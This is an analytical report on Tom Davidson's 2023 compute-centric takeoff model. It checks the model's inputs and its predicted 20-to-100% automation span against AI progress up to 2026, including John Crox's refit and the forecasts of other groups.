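# Testing the 2023 compute-centric takeoff model against AI progress from 2023 to 2026

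## What the 2023 model says and which of its claims can be checked

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being useful in some parts of the economy to being able to do all the thinking work that people do. If it took a few months, governments, companies and safety researchers would have little time to react, and a developer that was slightly ahead could gain a large advantage. If it took decades, the technology would have time to spread and institutions would have time to adjust.

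In June 2023 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a quantitative forecast of takeoff by its researcher Tom Davidson, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson (2023) estimated how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate all of them. The median estimate, about three years, came from a computer simulation called the Full Takeoff Model (the 2023 model). The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. It also built a website where anyone can change the model's inputs, which is described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

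Parts of the forecast can be checked against the three and a half years of evidence available by December 2026 on AI spending, chips, algorithms, revenue and the use of AI in research. Identifying those parts takes some care, because the model mixes inputs Davidson entered by hand with numbers the simulation computed from them.

### What the three years measure

The period from 20% to 100%, the 20-to-100 span, depends on how the model defines and weights cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is any work that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes most office work and much of a plumber's job, such as looking at the leak and deciding how to fix it. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020.

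AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could finish doing so within a year of making it a priority. To "automate" the task, there must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone now doing it.

Davidson separates the growth of AI's capabilities from the growth of its impact, and the three-year figure concerns capabilities. AI could therefore pass the 20% mark without replacing any workers, while most firms carried on as before and employment figures showed little change. Davidson thinks impact would probably lag because of regulation, caution and slow adoption, although very advanced AI might remove those delays.

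The 20% starting point is a convenient choice. A 5% mark could reflect one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, the stakes are large but the process is far from over. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it paid for labour, so 20% of tasks corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, and 1% to about $500 billion.

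The definition is precise, but no statistical agency collects the number. The full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, which Davidson's summary introduces, says such quantities are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable". Anyone estimating where AI stood on this scale in a given year has to infer it from evidence such as revenue, benchmarks and experiments with workers, and the estimates can differ widely.

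### How the model turns compute into automation

The model's basic quantity is effective compute. Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so Davidson multiplies the physical count by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020. If 2025 algorithms are ten times as efficient as 2020 ones, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. Three factors then determine the largest training run in the world:

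effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software here means algorithmic efficiency, and FLOP per dollar stands for the quality of the hardware. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

The addition is exact only for instantaneous growth rates, which Davidson uses throughout. A quantity growing at an instantaneous rate g is multiplied by e^g in a year, so a 40% rate multiplies it by 1.49. In a worked example in the longer report, the three factors grow at 30%, 40% and 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110%, which is about half an order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) a year. A millionfold increase, or 6 OOMs, therefore takes about 13 years.

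The model links automation to two thresholds of effective training compute. In the best-guess scenario, AI trained with 1e32 FLOP (a 1 followed by 32 zeros) can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI trained with 1e36 FLOP can perform all of them. The higher threshold is based on Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy study by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Its median estimate was 1e35 FLOP, which Davidson raised tenfold because performing every cognitive task is more demanding. When Davidson was writing, the largest known training run had used about 3e24 FLOP.

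The rest of the model works out how fast the largest training run grows. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three linked production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines human labour, physical capital and AI, and limits how far extra amounts of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At every time step, the simulation converts the size of the largest run into the share of tasks that AI can do, assigns those tasks to AI, and calculates the resulting research and output. Better chips, better algorithms and a richer economy then allow a larger run at the next step.

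Davidson used historical data to estimate how much progress research spending produces. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has recently come with about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software he used 1.25, which is partly a judgement. Researchers had found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every 16 months, which would imply a figure near 2.5. Davidson cut this in half, as Bio Anchors had done, on the reasoning that people improve fastest at what they can measure and that progress towards general AI would be slower.

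Automation then speeds up research further, since an AI that takes over half of research tasks frees people for the other half and at least doubles the work done in a year. This feedback is central to the theory, but it has limits. Hardware research needs equipment, and software research needs computing power for experiments, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not produce unlimited progress. The model also assumes that the existing approach to AI, scaled up and refined, is enough to reach full automation. It leaves out training data and any delay between building an AI and using it.

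### The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

The distance between the two thresholds is the effective compute gap. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, meaning that AI that can do all tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that can do 20% of them. He considered anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. The guess combines bounds and analogies, which the longer report weights from 1 to 5.

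Davidson gives the most weight to an upper bound on the gap between 20% and full automation. If full automation needs 1e36 FLOP and training runs of 3e24 FLOP had clearly not reached 20%, the gap is at most 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). (Davidson's summary gives 7.5 here, apparently by mistake; the longer report gives 12.) Davidson also judged that a system trained with 1e27 FLOP would still fall short of 20%, which lowers the upper bound to 9 OOMs.

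Differences between tasks suggest a wide gap. When the researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT language models' scores on a range of benchmarks, the easiest benchmark passed 90% some 4 to 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson subtracted a little for more efficient training methods, added 2 OOMs because paid work is far more varied than a set of language tests, and arrived at about 5. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, was similar in size to the first GPT model but took about 10,000 times as much compute to train. Tasks also differ in how long an AI must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. If early automation needs feedback after ten seconds and full automation needs feedback after a month, that difference alone accounts for about 5 OOMs.

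Evidence from single fields is mixed. GPT-3 had about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more steps of that size, about 5 OOMs in total, would carry AI from a fifth of language work to all of it. In Go, each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's program by 300 to 700 points. The world's best player is rated about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur, so 1 to 3 OOMs cover that gap.

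Evidence from human brains suggests an even narrower gap. Davidson inferred from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. He extrapolates this to a brain ten times as large, a step he calls heroic, and gets a gain of roughly 110 points, enough to take someone from doing few paid tasks to doing nearly all of them. A model ten times as large needs about a hundred times the training compute, so the gap would be 2 OOMs.

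The last consideration is that automating part of a job is awkward, because somebody has to prepare the inputs and check the outputs. Suppose every job draws on 90 out of 100 small tasks, and using AI is worthwhile only once it can handle 80 of the 90. Then nearly all jobs become automatable at about the same time, late in the process, and the gap between 20% and 100% automation is small.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer objected to how these pieces of evidence were combined. The gap is the difference between the easiest and the hardest valuable task for a machine, and much of the evidence can at best give a lower bound on it, the reviewer argued. Comparing human brains, for instance, does not show which tasks machines are unusually good or bad at. The reviewer favored using the highest lower bound instead of averaging them. By that method, 4 OOMs is probably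 too low, and takeoff would take longer if the rest of the model is right. The reviewer still thought a much faster takeoff quite likely, through algorithmic tricks that the model cannot represent.

The criticism of the averaging is sound, and Davidson partly concedes it, noting that the brain comparisons ignore AI's uneven strengths. However, the workplace argument points in the opposite direction, and it doesn't set a lower bound on the gap. The evidence is much better at ruling out a gap of 12 OOMs than at distinguishing a gap of 3 from one of 5. That distinction matters because, in the model, crossing each OOM takes about three years without help from automation.

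### From eight years to three

The headline figure emerged in stages, and the detours show how much each part of the model contributes.

| Calculation | Length of the span |
|---|---|
| Toy model: 4 OOMs at about 0.5 a year, with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs, automation left out | 12 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs, automation included | 5 years |
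| Monte Carlo median, after the typical gap shrinks to 3.3 OOMs | 4 years |
| Monte Carlo median, allowing for AI research being easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The toy model divides the distance to be covered, four OOMs, by the average growth rate of the largest run. At first the largest run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, because developers can claim a rising share of the world's chips. That source of growth runs out after roughly one OOM, and the rate falls to about 0.4. The average over the whole distance is near 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives eight years. The full model adds bottlenecks, such as the lag before new research money makes a difference, and these lengthen the eight years to twelve. Automation then cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5. More than half of the speed in the best-guess scenario therefore comes from AI's contribution to its own development and to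 the economy that pays for it.

Epoch AI's code for the Monte Carlo analysis ran 10,000 simulations, drawing the inputs for each at random from Davidson's ranges. It redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. This filter removes cases in which full automation is easy and the gap is wide, because AI would then have been doing far more in 2022 than it actually was. The median gap among the remaining cases is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4.

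The table compares the simulated results with Davidson's own probabilities. All figures are in years and are conditional on full automation arriving by 2100.

| Percentile | Simulation, general economy | Simulation, hardware and software research | Davidson's view, general economy | Davidson's view, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
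| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

(The summary's text gives 11 years for the simulation's 90th percentile, but its tables give 12.5.) The research columns are longer because they start counting when AI reaches 20% of research tasks, rather than 20% of the general economy. If AI research is easier to automate than other work, AI reaches the research threshold earlier, when it is still giving little help. By the time it reaches 20% of the general economy, AI may already be doing much of the research, and the remaining automation happens quickly.

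Davidson's own estimates extend further in both directions than the simulation's, but their medians are nearly the same. Sudden jumps in capability, which the simulation cannot produce, add about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. Delays in deploying AI and gathering data make the typical takeoff about 30% longer.

In these distributions, the simulated span is more than fifteen times as long at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. Spans of eighteen months and seven years both fall well within the forecast, so evidence for either can shift its centre without refuting the model.

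### What the model assumes about money and research

Much of the takeoff's speed depends on how fast spending on AI grows. In the model, spending grows at one set of rates before a point Davidson calls "wake up" and at another set after it. Wake up is when governments, investors and chip-makers realise what AI could be worth and begin to invest accordingly. The simulation assumes this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, equivalent to about $3 trillion of labour a year.

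Davidson's summary gives inconsistent rates for how fast the largest run's share of the world's computing power grows after wake-up. It describes the share as tripling each year but lists the growth rate as 72%. A 72% rate means a factor of 2.05 a year if it is instantaneous, or 1.72 if it is ordinary annual growth. Tripling requires an instantaneous rate of 110%. One passage in the longer report gives a guess of a tenfold rise every two years and correctly converts this to about 110%, but the report's totals use 75%, or 2.1 times a year. The lower figure also fits the toy model, because it reproduces the initial speed of roughly 0.7 OOMs a year, while tripling would give 0.8.

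The table below uses instantaneous rates, converts them to yearly multiples, and shows the disputed share as a range from 2.1 to 3. The multiples for the years up to 2030 come from the longer report's projected totals for 2030. The right-hand column covers only human investment, before any help from automation.

| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent worldwide on AI-capable chips | 5x from 2022 to 2030, about 1.2x a year | 22%: 1.25x a year, doubling about every 3 years |
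| Share of the world's AI compute in the largest run | about 80x from 2022 to 2030, or 1.7x a year; then flat | 2.1x to 3x a year, up to a ceiling of about 10% |
| Dollars spent on the largest run | from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, about 2.1x a year | 97%: 2.6x a year; then 1.25x once the share reaches its ceiling |
| FLOP per dollar | doubles about every 3 years | same pace at first; after more than ten years, doubles in about 0.8 years |
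| Software efficiency | doubles about every 2.5 years | 31%: doubles about every 2.2 years |
| Human spending on hardware research | 4% to 5%: about 1.05x a year | 17%: 1.19x a year, doubling about every 4 years |
| Human spending on software research | 20%: 1.22x a year | 25%: 1.28x a year |

In the longer report, Davidson describes his numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For chips, he looked at the revenue of the manufacturer TSMC (growing at 14% to 29%), munitions output in the Second World War (mostly growing at 20% to 45%) and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, then took a middle value. His 17% figure for hardware research draws on American defence research after 1950 and recent budgets at NVIDIA and ASML. He took the baseline for software research from counts of scientific authors in computer vision, the slowest-growing of three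 fields for which he had data.

In the table, spending on the largest training run grows almost as fast before wake-up as just after it, so training budgets that doubled every year would fit either column. Hardware research is a clearer marker of wake-up because its growth rate roughly quadruples at that point.

The second is the trigger itself. Davidson argues in the longer report that investors would probably act on impressive demonstrations, well before AI produced trillions of dollars in value. The simulation bases its trigger on a count of automatable tasks and doesn't model investors' expectations. Davidson lists this crude treatment of incentives among the model's limitations. If investors acted before automation reached the 6% mark, spending could match the right-hand column while automation still matched the left.

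### Inputs, outputs and dates

Everything in the table except FLOP per dollar and software is an input. Davidson assumed those growth rates, and the simulation carried them forward. FLOP per dollar and software are partly inputs and partly outputs, because the model calculates them from research spending using ratios that Davidson fitted or chose. The two thresholds, the 6% trigger, and the strength of the bottlenecks are also inputs. The outputs are the year of wake-up, the year of full automation, the 20-to-100 span, and the paths of software, hardware and world output once automation begins to contribute.

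If chip spending after 2023 grew at exactly 22% a year, that would show that Davidson guessed well about chip spending. It wouldn't show whether AI speeds up AI research in the way the model proposes, because a model with no feedback at all could use the same 22%. If spending grew at a different rate, one could rerun the simulation with the better number, and faster growth would shorten the time needed to cross the gap. Testing the mechanism would still require other evidence.

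The reviewer had asked for that sort of evidence in advance, specifically the earliest surprising predictions, from around 2027, so that readers could judge whether to trust the model. Davidson's summary comes close to providing this with its median doubling times, in years, at fixed distances from full automation.

| Time before full automation | Software | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
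| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Davidson admits that growth in the world-output column is too fast, because the model ignores delays in deployment. The software column is more useful for testing the model. Its doubling time barely changes for years, then halves and collapses. This change matters more than the level, which depends on the cautious starting value Davidson chose. Measurements available in 2023 already showed algorithms in particular fields doubling in efficiency every one to two years, so a doubling time of 1.2 years later on would not mean that full automation was two years away. Acceleration would be a better sign, provided that rising budgets and larger stocks of chips could not explain it by themselves.

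The inputs that matter most are not the easiest to check. When Davidson varied each parameter in turn from its cautious to its aggressive value, the full-automation requirement changed the span most, followed by the effective compute gap. Nobody can observe the requirement until AI meets it, or the whole gap until AI has crossed it. The next largest effects came from the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research. Growth in spending was not among the top seven.

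The arrival date is a separate prediction from the span. The median dates for full automation are 2043 in the Monte Carlo analysis, 2044 in the best-guess scenario and around 2040 in the central scenario of the interactive version. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports that a development copy of the model's website gives 2045, with a median span of 3.6 years. Most of the wait in these forecasts comes before the span begins, because AI was far from the 20% threshold in 2022 and, on Davidson's assumptions, effective compute would grow slowly. If AI passed 20% in 2027 and 100% in 2030, the span would be right even though the date would be wrong by more than a decade.

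The predicted date of full automation and the predicted span can move in opposite directions. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap means a lower 20% threshold. AI then reaches that threshold and starts helping with research sooner, so full automation arrives earlier, but the span is longer. A lower requirement for full automation brings the date forward and shortens the span, because it leaves less room for a wide gap and because developers start to cross the gap with more of the world's chips still available. Early progress is therefore evidence for a short span only to the extent that it shows full automation to be easier than Davidson thought. If it shows only that the 20% threshold was lower, it is evidence for a longer span.

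## The view that events point to a shorter span

The case for a span of less than three years starts from the pace of AI development since 2023. The effective compute of the largest training runs has grown much faster than the 2023 model assumed, so developers should cross any given gap sooner. By late 2024, AI was also doing some useful research work with far less effective compute than the model's best guess of the minimum needed. Full automation may therefore be easier to reach than Davidson thought.

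In 2025 John Crox put both observations into the model and got full automation in late 2028 instead of 2040. Scott Alexander drew on Crox's figures in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Bio Anchors and on Davidson's extension of it. Crox expects the climb to full automation to take a few years, which he calls slow, and expects the explosive growth to come mostly afterwards. His climb is still shorter than the original model's.

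### How the refit works

Crox calculated that effective compute grew by about 2.5x a year in the original settings of Epoch AI's interactive version of the model. Epoch AI's later measurements showed physical training compute growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithms becoming about 3x as efficient, which makes roughly 12x together. (Astral Codex Ten's figures for the same comparison are 3.6x and 10.7x.)

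Crox's claim that progress is five times faster than the model expected compares the yearly multiples, 12x and 2.5x. The gap is measured in OOMs, and in those units progress is 2.7 times as fast, at 1.08 OOMs a year rather than 0.4. At constant rates and with no help from automation, a gap of 4 OOMs takes 3.7 years to cross at 12x a year and ten years at 2.5x.

In his January 2023 post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that effective compute would grow by more than 5x a year, and possibly by 100x, between 20% and 100% automation. On Crox's numbers, it was already growing 12x a year before takeoff began, with very little help from AI. This is the strongest point in favour of a short span, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how much work AI can do.

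Crox couldn't enter 12x directly, because the model calculates algorithmic progress from research effort. He kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of effort brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4x a year, which makes efficiency grow about 3x a year (2.4 to the power 1.25). For hardware, he let training budgets grow 2.5x a year and attributed all of that growth to a rising share of the world's chips, because the AI boom had not yet greatly expanded chip production. Raising the growth in chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year would have sped up takeoff by only about four months.

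He also revised the full-automation requirement, in three steps. He first estimated the effective compute of the best systems of late 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose size and training data are public, took about 3e25 FLOP to train, or around 5e26 after adjusting for better algorithms since 2022. He had to guess the sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 from customer prices, which gave effective compute estimates of 5e26 and 1e27, and he settled on 1e27 as his overall figure.

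Next he judged that companies could use these systems to automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a range of 1% to 10%. His evidence was indirect. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, the best models matched human researchers given about four hours, though people did much better with more time. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected early automation to come through software engineering rather than through choosing what to investigate. Crox also reasoned that if AI did 1% of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, the researcher should be willing to pay around $500 a month for it, an amount he thought was, if anything, too low.

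The last step used the model's own automation curve, which the code derives from two numbers, the full-automation requirement and the gap. With a gap of 4 OOMs, AI can automate its first tasks 6 OOMs below the requirement, 5% of tasks 5.4 OOMs below it, 20% of tasks 4 OOMs below it, and 50% of tasks 2.3 OOMs below it. In Davidson's best-guess scenario the requirement is 1e36, so AI can't automate anything until training runs reach 1e30. If systems trained at 1e27 could already automate 2.5% of tasks, the whole curve had to move down. Crox put the remaining distance to full automation at a little over 5 OOMs, which lowers the requirement to about 2e32.

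The faster growth alone moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The lower requirement alone moves it to 2032, and the two together move it to late 2028. The span changes much less. Crox reports that his changes shorten what he calls crunch time, roughly the 20-to-100 span, from four years to two or three.

### Why the 2023 growth rate was too low

Alexander argues that Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and chip prices fairly well but algorithmic progress badly. They put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured 200%. Cotra said at the time that she had spent less effort on this part of her model than on any other.

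The low figure comes from the ImageNet study, whose fixed target was the score of a 2012 image classifier. Astral Codex Ten points out that later work found a tenfold difference in the apparent speed of algorithmic progress between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the large compute savings for the easy task of matching the old classifier, but much more remained to be found at the frontier.

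The ImageNet result corresponds to 1.7x a year. Cotra and Davidson then halved that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, to 1.3x a year out of caution. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 3x a year. On the same scale, the halving accounts for about 30% of the shortfall and the choice of ImageNet for the rest.

Alexander overstates the effect of the growth figures when he says that Crox recalculated the model with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030. In Crox's runs, the new growth rates alone put full automation in late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 comes from the lower requirement, which depends on the 2.5% estimate and the shape of the curve. Alexander also says that AI's contribution to its own development has barely begun to have an effect. If so, the fast growth up to early 2026 came from people and money, and it doesn't yet test the feedback that shortens the span in the model.

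### Three scenarios and their predictions

Crox found the interactive model too coarse for year-by-year forecasts, so he built three scenarios in spreadsheets.

| | Central | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that late-2024 AI could automate | 2.5% | 10% | 1% |
| Distance from 1% to 100% automation | 6 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Growth of training compute | 4x a year, slowing to 2.5x by about 2030 | no slowdown | 4x a year, slowing to 1.5x by the early 2030s |
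| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year, slowing to about 2.25x | 3x a year | 1.5x a year |
| Full automation | end of 2028 | end of 2026 | 2035 or 2036 |

The central scenario includes a slowdown because, at the existing pace, a leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres by about 2030. Crox thought this unlikely unless full automation looked very close. In the conservative scenario, the requirement rises to 1e35 and investment falls so far that Crox calls it an AI winter.

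In the central scenario, AI can automate about 10% of research tasks at the end of 2025, 20% at the end of 2026, 50% at the end of 2027 and all of them at the end of 2028. The span from 20% to 100% is therefore about two years. In the aggressive scenario, AI becomes able to automate more than a third of research tasks in 2025 and all of them a year later.

Crox described the world in each year. These are the central scenario's predictions for the two years that are now almost over.

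| Subject | By the end of 2025 | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 10% or more of tasks automatable, with suitable tools | 20% or more |
| Money | revenue of leading AI companies up 3x to 10x | a surge of investment in chips, energy and AI companies |
| Abilities | early agents start to work; the best models are expensive and fail in obvious ways | complex scientific reasoning, useful work on the web, strong first drafts of research papers and financial models |
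| Products | people in technology let AI read and draft their email | consumer products fall behind, as companies favour internal use and business contracts |
| Society | Anthropic probably reaches its own threshold for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse | most of society wakes up to AI; more regulatory oversight; mass layoffs in some industries |

Several of these predictions are so loose that almost any outcome would fit them. The revenue range and a prediction about pace are easier to check. Crox wrote that people would still do most AI research in 2026 and 2027, and that AI's help would barely speed up overall progress until 2028, when AI could do more than 80% of the research. His central scenario therefore includes a modest speed-up in 2026, so seeing one doesn't count against a span of two years.

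He also listed signs that would point to the aggressive scenario. Around the end of 2025, models would beat human researchers or reach the maximum score on nearly every cognitive benchmark published by 2024, including RE-Bench and the first three levels of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Soon afterwards, mathematics and computer science papers would appear for which AI had done most of the research. Leading AI companies' revenue would grow at least tenfold during 2025.

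Crox expected the data centres behind the leading models in 2027 to cost about $10 billion. He has since agreed with a reader that they will very likely cost more.

### Why an easier target shortens the span

Davidson had already tested a lower requirement in 2023, because some researchers thought his median of 1e36 FLOP was much too high. He repeated the Monte Carlo analysis with a distribution centred on about 1e31 FLOP, which moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2033 and shortened the median span from 2.9 years to 1.7.

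| Percentile | General economy, original | General economy, lower requirement | AI research, original | AI research, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

One of Davidson's two reasons for the change is that the requirement limits the size of the gap. Lowering the requirement to 1e31 cuts the widest possible gap from 11.5 OOMs to 6.5, so the simulation draws fewer wide gaps.

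The other reason is the supply of chips. If full automation is easy, AI reaches 20% automation early, while the largest run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, and developers can cover much of the gap by raising that share. If full automation is hard, developers have already used up this source of growth by the time AI reaches 20%, and must wait for better chips, better algorithms and new factories. In Davidson's toy model, a gap of 2 OOMs takes two or three years to cross, while a gap of 4 OOMs takes eight.

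The effect on Davidson's own beliefs was smaller but still large. In his January 2023 post, he gave a 25% chance that the span would be under one year and a 50% chance that it would be under three years. He wrote that with a median requirement of 1e31, those figures would be about 40% and 70%.

A very small gap would shorten the span further. Davidson notes in the same post that human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and that a model three times as large needs about ten times the training compute. If a chimpanzee couldn't do 20% of paid tasks even with the best possible training, the gap might be a single OOM, which developers would cross in eleven months at 12x a year. But like the comparison of human brains, this comparison doesn't account for AI's uneven strengths, which Davidson regards as the main reason to expect a wide gap.

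The research columns are the most relevant to Crox's result, because his two years run from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks. The comparable median in the 2023 model is 4.3 years, or 3.7 with the lower requirement, rather than the headline three. In both versions, roughly one simulation in six gives a research span of two years or less. Davidson's lower requirement is less than a tenth of Crox's, yet it shortens the median research span by only about seven months. A lower requirement can't produce a two-year span by itself, so faster growth accounts for most of the shortening in Crox's refit.

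### How much the refit says about the span

Crox acknowledges that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data. An error in it would have a limited effect on the date. His method gives a requirement of about 1e33 if the true share was 1%, and about 7e31 if it was 10%. The difference is a little over one OOM, or about a year of growth at 12x.

The larger assumption is that the gap stays the same. Crox observed AI doing more than the best-guess scenario allowed and concluded that every threshold was lower. The observation fits just as well with a wider gap and a full-automation requirement that is still 1e36. In that case, AI had 9 OOMs to go in late 2024, and 6.3 of them lie between 20% and 100% automation on the model's curve. Even at 12x a year, covering those 6.3 OOMs would take nearly six years without help from automation. AI's ability to do the easiest 2.5% of research tasks is weak evidence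 of how hard the last 20% will be, and the model connects the two only because its code calculates both from the same pair of numbers.

Davidson also does not believe that the curve has exactly that shape. He expects the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, whereas the code makes it half as large. With the shape he expects, Crox's method would give a requirement up to two orders of magnitude higher and a later date.

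Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected full automation much sooner than Davidson did, ran the interactive model in 2023 with a requirement of 3e29, a gap of 2 OOMs and twice the returns to software research. In his run, AI could automate 4% of research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with runaway growth in mid-2028. Crox's central scenario follows nearly the same path with a requirement several hundred times higher and a gap of 4 OOMs. Evidence that AI is on schedule for 2026 would therefore support both versions equally, even though they disagree about the size of the gap, which matters most for the span.

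The two-year figure also depends on a jump that Crox added by hand. His spreadsheets leave out the model's feedback loops until the final year, when AI goes from doing half of all research tasks to doing all of them. On the model's curve, that is a rise of 2.3 OOMs in twelve months, about twice the growth rate of the preceding years. The size of the jump agrees with his altered simulation, in which effective compute rises by about 10 OOMs in the two years around full automation, with three-quarters of the rise coming afterward. But Crox estimates that the feedback brings full automation forward by one or two years, so without it his central scenario has a span of three to four years.

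The simulation may also overstate how fast the feedback works. It appears to recalculate the largest training run continuously, as if a company could use a new algorithm in a finished model the moment someone discovered it. Real developers train models for months and release a few a year.

The starting point is uncertain too. In the spreadsheets, automation of research reaches 20% at the end of 2026. In the altered simulation, 2025-generation AI systems have already reached that level, because the curve rises steeply at low levels of automation. Crox treats this as an artefact and expects a smoother climb. If the simulation's date were right, the span to late 2028 would be about three years.

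Later forecasts have moved towards Crox's date, though not all the way. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from an earlier estimate of 15%. On that estimate, Crox's central date is possible but early.

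An earlier date for advanced AI doesn't necessarily mean a faster takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), members of the forecasting group moved their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. They made only minor changes to their assumptions about takeoff, which slightly sped up one member's forecast.

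## The views that three years is about right or too short

Faster growth in effective compute shortens takeoff only if the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the 2023 model assumes and developers face no delays that the model leaves out. Some forecasters accept most of the evidence for fast progress but still expect takeoff to last a few years, because experiments, training runs and changes to how people work take time. Others expect it to last longer, either because the last tasks will be much harder to automate than the first or because extra research effort will achieve less than the model predicts.

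### Davidson's corrections to his own model

Davidson thought his simulation was somewhat too fast in the typical case. In the long summary that Open Philanthropy published, he made the typical span about 30% longer to allow for delays the simulation leaves out. AI companies need time to start using a new system in their research, people need time to move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs, and developers have to do laborious preparation, such as gathering data.

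These delays matter because the model's acceleration depends on people moving immediately to the tasks AI can't do. If they do, automating a share x of research tasks multiplies the work done in a year by at least 1/(1 − x), which is 1.25 at 20% and 4 at 75%. A company that needs a year to reorganise gets the benefit a year late. Davidson expected short lags in AI research and chip-making, which don't deal with the public and so face less regulation and distrust. He thought moving people would be a problem mainly where AI took over entire jobs, since someone whose job is only partly automated can spend more time on the rest.

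Data could lengthen or shorten takeoff. The supply of high-quality data wasn't doubling every one to three years, so tasks that need new data could slow the last part of takeoff. If developers found a quick way to produce such data, they could cross part of the gap with better data instead of more compute.

A 30% increase would raise the simulation's median from 2.9 years to 3.8, but Davidson's own median is 3 because he also added ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year. Most of that addition is for a sudden jump in capability, and he gave about 6% to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The two corrections nearly cancel, and applying both to the simulated distribution gives a median of a little over three years. Someone who rules out sudden jumps would expect almost four years. His estimate leaves out any unusual effort to slow down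 because of catastrophic risks.

He also gave a general reason to doubt that the span would last decades. Suppose that AI short of full automation earns tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that full automation doesn't need an extreme amount of compute. That income would attract enormous investment, and the AI would speed up research, so the largest training run would probably have enough compute for full automation within about ten years. For the span to be much longer, one of the two assumptions would have to be false.

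Davidson and Houlden's later work, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models software progress once AI has taken over all AI research. The result depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to software research, the penalty for working in parallel and the distance to the limits of software. In 2023 Davidson had already put about 65% on a temporary phase in which AI improves software faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware, and had expected superintelligence within a year of full automation. An explosion after full automation is compatible with a span of either three or six years before it.

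### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) simulates the automation of AI research and uses different milestones from Davidson's.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | all of a leading AI company's coding, replacing its whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | all AI software research, with judgement about experiments that matches the best human researcher's |
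| Superintelligent AI Researcher | exceed the company's best researcher by twice the distance between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | exceed the best humans by twice the distance between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

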